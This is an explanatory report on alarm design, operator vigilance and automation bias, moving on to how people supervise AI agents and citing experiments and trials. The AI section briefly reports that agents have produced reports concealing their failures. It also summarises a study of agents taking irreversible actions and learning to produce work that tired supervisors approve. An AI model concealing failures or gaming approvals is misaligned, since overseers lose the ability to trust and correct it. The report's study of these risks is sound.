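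HSE adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. If a tank's level is rising by 1 per cent a minute and an operator needs ten minutes to find and close the right valve, the alarm should sound by the time the tank is 90 per cent full. But if the tank routinely fills to 80 per cent, an alarm set at 75 per cent would sound every time, and people would learn to ignore it.

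In rationalisation, a team of specialists and operators goes through a plant's alarms and records why each one exists. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that an existing plant can often start with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. This takes much less work than reviewing every alarm, but it won't be enough if the alarm priorities are badly wrong.

Priorities indicate which alarm to deal with first, so they are useful only if few alarms have the highest priority. The recommended split is roughly 80 per cent low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. Hills's university dissertation on two companies' alarm systems found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended limit, which would be 25 to 30 per cent if the limit was 5. Engineers have a reason to set priorities too high, because one who sets a priority too low may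 have to answer for it after an accident, while one who sets it too high adds only slightly to a problem that no single person caused.

Suppression keeps an active alarm off the operator's screen. An operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time, or a designer can program the system to hide alarms that follow from a known cause. If a pump has stopped, for example, the system can report the stopped pump and hide the low-flow alarms downstream. But the program may rely on a bad signal. At Three Mile Island, a program that relied on the light indicating a closed valve could have hidden the readings that suggested the valve was open.

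The IChemE Safety Centre combines targets from the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart:

| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long period, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 or 10, depending on the standard | More than 20 |

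An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. On the first target, about one alarm every ten minutes, an operator would get about 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 in one 12-hour shift, almost 120 times as many. They were investigating an incident, so the day may not have been typical, but the same account puts the usual number at three or four hundred a day or more.

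The target for time in flood is weak on its own. One per cent of a year is almost 88 hours, so a plant could have a five-hour flood like Milford Haven's once a year and still meet the target easily. Such a flood would exceed the limit on alarms in any ten minutes, so plants need to use both measures. The targets are benchmarks for large plants with central control rooms rather than known limits on what a person can handle, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them.

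Even a good alarm system gives limited protection, because someone still has to respond correctly. According to HSE's *Control systems*, operators in a well-designed system are usually assumed to fail to do so 1 time in 10. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to 1 in 100. If a tank would otherwise overflow once every 10 years, an alarm and an operator with a 1 in 10 failure rate would reduce that to once every 100 years. For a hazard that could kill many people, a designer would probably want an automatic shutdown as well.

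### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a system checks a piece of equipment regularly and a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The alarm catches 95 per cent of faults and sounds by mistake in 1 per cent of checks when there is no fault. Over 100,000 checks, it would produce these results:

| | Number of checks | Alarm sounds | No alarm |
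|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| No fault | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 | 98,906 |

Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 9 per cent. Faults are so rare that even a small error rate across all the normal checks produces over ten times as many false alarms as real ones. An operator who assumes that the next alarm is false will usually be right, so she can easily learn to ignore alarms, and it is hard to criticise her for this until she ignores a real one.

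Catching more faults would barely change this. If the alarm caught every one, the share of real alarms would still be only about 9 per cent. Reducing false alarms makes far more difference, but it usually has a cost. By the signal-detection formula used for people on watch, raising this alarm's threshold until false alarms fell to 0.1 per cent would also cut the share of faults it catches to about 81 per cent. Another option is to require two sensors to agree:

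| Design | Faults caught out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarm | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Higher threshold | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two sensors that must agree | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The last row applies only if the sensors' errors are independent. Two sensors on the same corroded pipe or the same power supply may well fail together, and then the second adds much less. The best design also depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. Losing a minute's work to a false alarm may be worthwhile to avoid an explosion, provided that the operator still responds to the next alarm.

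### Ecological interface design

Better alarms can't help with a fault that nobody thought to create an alarm for. In 1992 the engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed ecological interface design, an approach to displays meant to help operators with unforeseen faults too. A conventional display gives each sensor its own indicator and leaves the operator to combine the readings. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted designers to start from the plant's purposes and the physical laws that govern it, such as the conservation of mass and energy, and show those relations on the screen.

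Suppose 50 kilograms of water a second flow into a tank and 30 flow out. The tank should gain 20 kilograms a second, or 1,200 in a minute. If the level shows a gain of only 600, 10 kilograms a second are unaccounted for. On a conventional display, the operator would see three numbers, none past an alarm limit. An ecological display might put the expected rise beside the actual one, so she could see at a glance that they didn't match. She would still have to find out whether the tank was leaking or a meter was wrong. But the designer wouldn't have needed to predict either fault, because either one would make the readings violate conservation of mass.

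This approach would also have suited Three Mile Island. Water at 300°C stays liquid at 150 bar, roughly the operating pressure of this type of reactor, but boils at 70 bar. Operators who see temperature and pressure separately have to remember or look up the boiling point. If both are plotted on a graph with the boiling line drawn in, operators can see how close the water is to boiling. In cognitive-load theory's terms, the graph replaces several interacting elements with one comparison. After the accident, US regulators required reactors of this type to display the margin to boiling directly.

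Much of the early evidence for ecological displays came from students running a small simulated plant. In 2008 Catherine Burns and colleagues reported a more realistic test, with licensed operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. They compared ecological displays with traditional ones and with a modern set designed around users' needs. A procedure covered the fault in only some of the scenarios.

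The ecological displays improved situation awareness in the scenarios without a procedure, mainly while operators were still detecting the problem. The improvement appeared on two separate measures, and in the conditions where the theory predicts the largest benefit. In the other conditions the displays brought no clear improvement, and operators using them sometimes had lower awareness. Because the benefit depended on a particular combination of display, scenario and phase, it is less certain than a general improvement would be. Better awareness also does not guarantee better control of the plant. Two of the researchers, Skraaning and Jamieson, were later involved in a dispute over how to measure awareness in such simulators.

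Bainbridge had raised a different concern, that operators may learn less about a plant when a very clear display lets them take everything in without effort. People remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. A six-month study by Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente, published in 1998, gives this some support. People using an ecological display could develop a deeper understanding of a simulated plant, but only if they reflected on what it showed them. Those who merely reacted to it could end up with shallow knowledge.

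### How plants differ from cockpits

Plants usually change more slowly than aircraft, which gives operators time to work out what is wrong. But some failures are too fast for any operator. Bainbridge's example was a pressurised-water reactor, which can fail within seconds. The Kemeny Commission suspected that designers had concentrated on large, sudden leaks, which the automatic systems would have to handle, and neglected slow ones in which people had time to intervene and make things worse.

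Larger crews should help as well, since a colleague can question a mistaken diagnosis. At Three Mile Island, supervisors and engineers joined the four people on the control-room shift, but they also had difficulty working out what was happening. Extra people are most useful if they can look at the evidence afresh, and less useful if they are told on arrival that the relief valve is closed. Some plants have crews no larger than a cockpit's. At Milford Haven, two operators had to deal with the last 275 alarms.

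The greater difference between airliners and refineries may be in how many faults their procedures don't cover. Airlines fly hundreds of nearly identical aircraft, so one crew's experience can improve the instructions for all the others. A refinery may be the only one of its kind, and its owners may alter it over the years. The owners of the Milford Haven refinery had modified it without assessing the possible consequences.

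Procedures sometimes miss faults that people foresaw. A 1974 study for the US government found that small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island were much more likely than the large ones regulators concentrated on. The Commission wrote that, with more than 400 reactor-years of operation in the country by 1979, such an accident "should have been expected". The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve still didn't explain that water would keep escaping until someone closed the backup valve.

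Operators therefore have to fill the gaps in their instructions, and Bainbridge thought it ironic to train them to follow procedures and then rely on their intelligence. Operators can't rehearse an unknown fault, but she suggested that they could practise solving problems with the information they have. That advice has some support from the experiments in which chemical engineering students diagnosed faults better after such practice than after studying worked examples.

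## Does AI assistance create the same problems?

An AI assistant could help with faults that no procedure covers. A dispatcher could describe an unfamiliar combination of failures and get a suggested cause and a list of switching steps within seconds. She would then have to judge whether they were right, and current AI differs from autopilots and alarm systems in ways that affect how hard that judgment is.

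### How AI differs from older automation

An autopilot's work is easy to check, because the crew can compare the altimeter with the altitude they set. But AI output is often open-ended. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long texts and computer code often have no single correct answer to compare them with. The problem grows with AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal on their own, such as planning, writing and testing a program. To check a ten-step switching plan, a dispatcher has to keep the steps, the state of the network and the safety limits in mind together, so open-ended output should increase her cognitive load. She may stay more vigilant, though, since reading varied plans is less monotonous than watching a pointer.

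AI errors can also be hard to recognise. A failed sensor may freeze or give an impossible reading, but a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can produce an invented fact as fluently as a true one. AI agents have produced reports that concealed their failures. In signal-detection terms, plausible errors reduce sensitivity because faulty work looks like sound work. Such errors should both increase load and weaken vigilance.

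A pilot can learn the quirks of one autopilot over several years, but an AI system may do one task well and fail at another that looks similar, and an update can change which tasks it does well. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the system's abilities. Working out what the software can do adds to a person's cognitive load. It could also improve or worsen vigilance. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. But a dispatcher may not realise that an update has changed her software until it gives her a bad plan.

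An AI agent can produce work faster than a person can check it, which causes a problem much like an alarm flood. If an agent writes 600 lines of code in five minutes, a careful reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour needs two hours to check them. Programmers can usually let the work wait, which keeps their load down, but a dispatcher with a failing network can't. A long queue probably reduces vigilance too. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention to the steps.

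AI could also reduce cognitive load. If an assistant put a line's flow, its limit and the right procedure into one answer, the dispatcher wouldn't have to search several screens for them. All these expectations come from research on older automation, though, and few experiments have tested them on people who supervise AI agents.

### Programmers supervising a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise an agent that wrote short Python programs. Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly failed an automatic check in another, and passed the check despite a hidden defect in the remaining one. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. People could read, edit and test the code and question the agent. They moved on once the code had passed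 the check and they were satisfied.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a cancelled charge did not reveal the defect. A charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 would have revealed it, because the code would have given a total of 50 instead of zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (28 per cent) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51 per cent) in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

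Most of them had done some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each hidden defect:

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without following this route, bringing the total to 28. The largest loss came early, when people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases the evidence of a defect was on the screen and the person didn't recognise it. In the second round people checked about as often as before but were better at interpreting what they found. Between rounds they had seen how their first three programs turned out, so they knew code could pass the check and still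 be wrong.

This is closer to automation bias than to what happened to Mackworth's participants, who missed signals after watching for too long. People relied on a passed check instead of their own judgement. The checking may even have made them more confident without making them more accurate.

Skill seems to have helped. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of their hidden defects and the six beginners 17 per cent, which fits the idea that schemas leave more working memory for spotting problems, though the groups are tiny. Experience with AI agents made no difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, but this doesn't prove that slower checking works, because fixing a defect also takes time. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were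 reading or thinking. An employer who measured supervision by keystrokes could therefore rate successful supervision as poor.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50 per cent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and one more success would have doubled it. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

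The experiment also had no group that wrote the code without an agent, so it can't show whether people let more defects through with an agent than they would have created themselves. Two-thirds of the agent's programs were faulty at first, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than a good commercial tool would. But nothing depended on the result, and one participant said they would have checked more if the work had been more serious. Real projects are also much larger than a single function, and other people often review the code.

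### Do doctors get worse without AI?

Colonoscopy offers better evidence of how months of AI use affect skills, which an experiment lasting an hour or two can't show. During the examination, a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. It resembles an alarm more than a coding agent, because it produces a simple mark that the doctor can check at once.

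*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From late 2021, AI software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

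The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused without it. That is more likely than a loss of the ability to recognise adenomas, which doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months.

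There are other explanations. The doctors' workload also rose, from 795 to 1,382 examinations, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this extra work might account for the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

Chance may also have contributed, because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average. The highest starting rate, 39.7 per cent, fell by 12.1 points, while the rates at the two centres that started at about 22 per cent fell by roughly 1 and 4 points.

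The results of examinations with AI also fit the theory poorly. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent without it in the earlier period, although this difference could be due to chance. If reliance on AI were the whole explanation, one would expect doctors using it to detect at least as many adenomas as before. Lower detection both with and without AI suggests that the patients or working conditions had also changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

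A Norwegian trial took the software away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
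| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Afterwards they did about as well as they had at the start, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. However, the less experienced doctors were still learning throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

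Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using the software altogether, so the harm may occur only while people are in the habit of using AI. A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 patients over three years at a centre where half the examination rooms had AI. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. However, ordinary learning over the three years could have offset some harm.

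*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That result has several rival explanations, and two other studies found no decline. Together they are a good reason to run a randomised trial, but they don't establish that AI erodes doctors' skill.

Research on mammograms (breast X-rays) is similarly mixed. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. In a study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, senior trainees detected 64 per cent of cancers with AI and 55 per cent without it. Consultants improved only from 68.5 to 70.5 per cent, which could be due to chance. As in Norway, the people with most to learn gained most, but the Singapore study doesn't show how well they would read mammograms if they got used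 to AI and then lost it.

### Trials in air traffic control

Researchers often describe AI tests as having a "human in the loop", but the human's job can vary widely. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two programs on exercises from a British course for trainee controllers. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes. Each program controlled simulated traffic for three half-hour runs while instructors graded it.

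In January 2025, both programs were unsatisfactory on safety. By August, a revised Hawk was satisfactory at controlling, planning and coordination, but it still failed on safety. Neither program had let aircraft get too close, but the instructors objected that some of the programs' instructions would keep aircraft apart only if the wind, the pilots' response times and everything else went as expected. A supervisor who looked only at whether the aircraft stayed apart would have missed these errors, much as the programmers missed defects in code that passed its check.

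The people in this trial were examiners. No controller shared the work with Hawk or Falcon, so the grades measure the programs and can't show how AI affects a controller's workload or attention.

*AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator for testing assistants that warn pilots and controllers of conflicts. The demonstration assistant combines radio calls, camera images and aircraft positions. When two aircraft were due to use the same runway, its first warning came after 7.7 seconds on average. An aircraft landing at 140 knots covers about 550 metres in that time. Pilots and controllers can take part in the simulation, but the 7.7-second average measures only the software's speed. Fast warnings could still distract a busy controller, or come so often that she learns to ignore them.

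Neither project involved power-grid or plant operators. To find out whether an AI adviser would help them, researchers would need to have operators work through the same faults with and without it. They would also need to include some faults that the adviser got wrong and record how soon the operators noticed the mistakes.

Siddique argues, without testing the theory in a trial, that an AI-written list of hazards narrows engineers' search for what could go wrong in a plant or machine. The theory is that engineers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking the list and only the rest looking for what it left out. This is plausible, and the programmers who only reran the supplied example made a similar mistake, but the percentages are Siddique's own estimates.

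### Does supervising AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem makes itself worse. Agents can take damaging or irreversible actions, and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions beforehand, so someone has to supervise them as they work. The supervisor can't read everything an agent produces, so she uses shortcuts, such as trusting its plan or a passed test. Since the agent does the work, she gets less practice at it and becomes worse at judging it, which extends Bainbridge's point about plant operators. She then approves more bad work. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train later versions on them, those versions will learn to produce the work that tired people approve most easily.

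Some parts of this argument have much better support than others:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People approve faulty work after poor checks | Direct, from the coding-agent experiment, though it was small and in a laboratory |
| Agents produce more than supervisors can follow | Mostly developers' accounts of their own work |
| Using AI weakens people's unaided performance | Mixed, from colonoscopy |
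| Supervising agents weakens the ability to supervise them | Indirect, from self-reports and other tasks |
| Training on approvals makes supervision harder | A prediction, supported by signs that people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them |

The argument depends most on the claim that supervising weakens the ability to supervise. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. But writing an essay isn't supervising an agent, and reduced connectivity during a task doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost any ability. A better test would compare people who supervise agents with people who do the same work by hand, giving both groups the same faulty work to check at the start and again after several months.

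The best counter-evidence comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, described in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. For half the women, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard practice.

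With AI, radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do and screening detected 29 per cent more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Doctors diagnosed cancer between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (about 82 and 93 women), according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The researchers concluded only that AI was no worse on this measure.

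The 44 per cent fall in task load doesn't measure how hard each reading felt. Still, the trial is strong evidence that AI can reduce work and improve results at the same time. It may have succeeded partly because a radiologist still read every image instead of just approving the AI's findings. The trial doesn't show how well radiologists would read without AI after ten years of using it.

AI has also helped in ordinary use. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which doctors of every skill level found more adenomas with AI. This conflicts with the lack of benefit among experienced doctors in Norway. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 doctors from the American study.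 Half thought the software gave too many false alerts, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

Critics could also say that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that they have to authorise as it works. The coding experiment gives some support to both sides. Participants fixed far more defects after seeing their first results, but their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. They also learned of their mistakes within the session, while a programmer at work may not hear of a defect for months.

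Another objection is that AI will become reliable enough to need little supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown this and that people still have to supervise today's systems. Greater reliability would reduce the total harm from failures, but if people respond to AI as they did to older automation, they would also become less likely to notice the failures that remained.

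### What Mitchell and colleagues propose

Mitchell and colleagues divide the responsibility between the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Developers could ask a supervisor to record her own view before she sees the agent's, limit what the agent may do without permission, and group related actions so that she can review them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between jobs, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could choose supervisors who know the work and don't benefit from approving it, and drop targets that reward quick approval. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Their paper doesn't test these measures.

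Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the supervisors. Software could flag someone whose reviews get shorter while her approval rate stays the same, though this might only mean that the agent's work has become easier to check. They accept that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance.

A more promising way to check is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the supervisor catches them. If she doesn't, her employer could give her a break or more training. The employer would also know which errors she had missed, and so could give her the kind of feedback that helped students in Robison's vigilance experiments. But if alertness fades after one correct task, as the small comparison in the coding experiment suggests, the errors would have to be frequent, and finding them would use up some of the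 time that the agent saved. A false fault in a live control room could also distract a dispatcher from a real one, so planting faults in a simulator would be safer.

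## How should people and machines divide the work over time?

Most automation does the same share of the work throughout a shift. A power grid dispatcher's software may do as much on a quiet night, when she has little else to do, as it does during a blackout. She would probably be better off if it did less on quiet nights and more in emergencies. She also needs some practice at the work the software normally does.

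Designers and employers have four main ways to arrange this, which they can combine:

| Approach | How it should help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The operator decides when to use automation | She knows what the software is doing because she chose it | Deciding takes effort, often when she is busiest |
| The machine hands a task back from time to time | Doing the task renews her attention and gives her practice | She may do it less well than the machine |
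| Software adjusts its share to her measured load | She gets help when overloaded and work when underloaded | Sensors make mistakes, and every change takes attention |
| The employer rotates staff or gives them breaks | Rest restores attention | More staff and more handovers between them |

### Leaving the decision to the operator

An operator may know something that the software doesn't, for example that a repair crew is about to bring a pump back into service. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an experiment in which students supervised several autonomous vehicles. The students performed better and felt more confident when they chose the amount of automation themselves than when software changed it in response to their performance. But choosing also increased their workload.

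That is a serious drawback because operators usually want help when they are already busy. O'Hara and Higgins note that operators sometimes skip this kind of action to save effort, so the help may stay off when they need it most.

Designers of new nuclear plants have still mostly let operators choose how much to automate. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, for example, lets them choose between manual control, advice and automatic control during normal operation. If the reactor shuts down suddenly, control returns to manual. This puts people in charge of an unusual situation, but it takes away some of their help just as their work increases.

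### Handing a task back for a while

The best-known test of temporary manual control followed up the finding that people overlook the failures of consistently reliable automation. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) used a flight simulation much like the one that produced that finding, with three half-hour sessions. Participants did other tasks while automation monitored the engines, and they had to notice when the automation failed.

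In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been detecting too few failures took it over. The task stayed automated throughout for the control groups. Everyone had detected few failures during the first 40 minutes, but the first two groups detected significantly more after the ten minutes of manual work. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66 per cent.

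This is a large benefit for ten minutes' work, but the cause is unclear. Doing the task may have reminded people what a failure looks like, or it may have broken the monotony, as a telephone call did in Mackworth's clock test. The experiment also ended 40 minutes after the manual spell, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that directly tested whether changing the division of work helps people deal with failed automation.

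Ten minutes of manual work in every 90 would add up to 40 minutes in a six-hour shift. A power company might accept that on a quiet night, when a slightly clumsy adjustment would do little harm, but not when the network is under strain. The reactor company NuScale had a similar plan when O'Hara and Higgins visited in 2016. Its operators would periodically do normally automated tasks by hand, much as American regulators encourage airline pilots to do.

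### Adjusting automation to the operator's load

Adaptive automation changes its share of the work without waiting for the operator to ask. When the trigger is her mental load, it goes through four steps:

1. It estimates her load, for example from her heartbeat, her eye movements or her speed on a second task.
2. It compares the estimate with a threshold.
3. If the estimate has crossed the threshold, it takes over a task or gives one back.
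4. It tells her what has changed, perhaps with a tone and a message on the screen.

Designers can also use an operator's mistakes or an event like a reactor shutdown as triggers. An event is easier to detect than a state of mind, but it gives only a rough idea of how much a particular person can handle.

The thresholds need some care. Suppose software scores a dispatcher's load from 0 to 1 every minute, and can help by sorting her minor alarms, which lowers her load by 0.2. A designer might use a single threshold, so that help is on whenever the last score was above 0.8 and off otherwise. Or she might use two, so that help starts above 0.8 and stops only below 0.5. Here is what would happen if a line failed in the second minute and the trouble lasted for six:

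| Minute | Load without help | One threshold: load | One threshold: help | Two thresholds: load | Two thresholds: help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Off | 0.70 | Off |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Off | 0.85 | Off |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.65 | On | 0.65 | On |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Off | 0.65 | On |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | On | 0.65 | On |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Off | 0.65 | On |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.65 | On | 0.65 | On |
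| 8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Off | 0.45 | On |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Off | 0.65 | Off |

With one threshold, the software switches the help off once it has lowered the dispatcher's load to 0.65, and her load then rises again. The division of work changes six times in nine minutes, compared with twice when there are two thresholds.

Two thresholds prevent this only if the gap between them is larger than the effect of the help. If the software took over enough work to cut her load from 0.85 to 0.45, the help would switch off again a minute later. The designer could widen the gap, hand over smaller tasks, or make each arrangement last for a minimum time. O'Hara and Higgins also cite a suggestion that the software should wait briefly before acting, in case the high load doesn't last. However, the delay would leave a dispatcher without help at the start of an emergency.

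### Does it matter when the help comes?

Many experiments can't show whether adapting to the operator is useful, because they compare adaptive automation with no automation. If people do better with adaptive automation, they may be benefiting from the help itself, regardless of when it turns on.

One experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe separated the effect of getting help from the effect of its timing. Students did a tracking task while researchers recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). One group got help when their own signals showed rising workload. Each person in a second group got help on the same schedule as someone in the first, regardless of their own state. The first group tracked better and reported less workload, so the timing seems to have mattered.

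Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, studied both how much to automate and when. Students tracked and eliminated targets on a screen while monitoring a separate gauge. Control alternated between the student and the computer on a fixed schedule, with a low, intermediate or high level of automation. The level mainly affected students' performance on the targets and their situation awareness. Performance was best at low levels, and situation awareness was best at intermediate levels. The scheduling of control mainly affected their workload and how well they monitored the gauge.

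Designers therefore can't expect good timing to make up for a badly chosen level of automation, or the other way round. However, the schedule wasn't based on how busy the students were, so the experiment doesn't test whether software can choose the right moment.

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) later tested an EEG trigger for automation in air traffic control. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, they report a trial with twelve student controllers in a realistic simulator in Toulouse. The automation came on mostly when traffic was demanding, and the students' workload fell. This shows that an EEG trigger can detect busy periods in a simulator. It is weaker evidence that good timing helps, because the researchers compared the triggered automation with no extra automation.

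Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, dealt with the opposite problem. Their system used EEG and eye tracking to detect when a controller's vigilance was falling, then reduced the automation to give the controller more to do. In a test with 14 professional controllers, it kept them more involved in the work. This is especially relevant to quiet control rooms, where an operator whose attention is slipping is unlikely to notice and ask for less help.

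In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies and found that, on average, adaptive automation reduced workload by about 0.50 standard deviations and improved performance by about 0.35. Measures related to safety, such as situation awareness and recovery from failures, improved by about 0.30, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.05. Some studies compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and others compared it with manual work, so part of the average benefit may come from having any automation at all, rather than from making it adaptive.

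Johnson also found that systems triggered by the operator's state brought the largest gains, and those triggered by poor performance the smallest and least consistent. Performance may be a late signal, because people can often keep performing well for a while by trying harder. By the time a dispatcher starts making mistakes, she may already have lost track of the fault.

### Mistaken sensors

Bodily signals change for many reasons besides mental load. O'Hara and Higgins mention emotion, speech and the surroundings, as well as differences between people. Even a sensor that is usually right could often step in at the wrong time. Suppose a dispatcher is overloaded for 18 minutes of a six-hour shift, and the software classifies 90 per cent of minutes correctly, whether she is overloaded or not:

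| | Minutes | Software turns help on |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | 18 | 16 |
| Not overloaded | 342 | 34 |

About two-thirds of the help would come when she didn't need it, for the same reason that most alarms for a rare fault are false. Unneeded help does less harm than a false alarm if it only sorts a few messages. It could do more harm if it took over a task she was in the middle of, or left her with nothing to do.

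### The cost of a handover

Changing the division of work itself places a demand on the operator. Rowan (2023, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*) ran three experiments with 40 people each, mostly mid-career military officers. They did several tasks at once in a simplified flight simulation, including keeping a moving target centred. In the third experiment, this tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every five minutes.

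Workload appeared to rise for up to 30 seconds after a switch, judging by people's pupils and their own ratings. In the nine-minute example with one threshold, six switches could therefore mean three minutes of extra load, compared with one minute for two switches. Rowan didn't find a drop in performance around the switches, so people seem to have coped with the extra load. A dispatcher in an emergency may have less capacity to spare. O'Hara and Higgins describe another experiment in which changes in automation made performance worse when people were already very busy.

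People can also miss the change. In Rowan's third experiment, 15 of the 40 participants didn't immediately notice that tracking had become automatic, even though they had been trained to look for the six cues that signalled it. Adaptive automation could create the kind of mode confusion that has troubled airline pilots. A dispatcher who doesn't notice that the software has started sorting her alarms might take a short list as a sign that the network is healthy.

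### Who has the final say?

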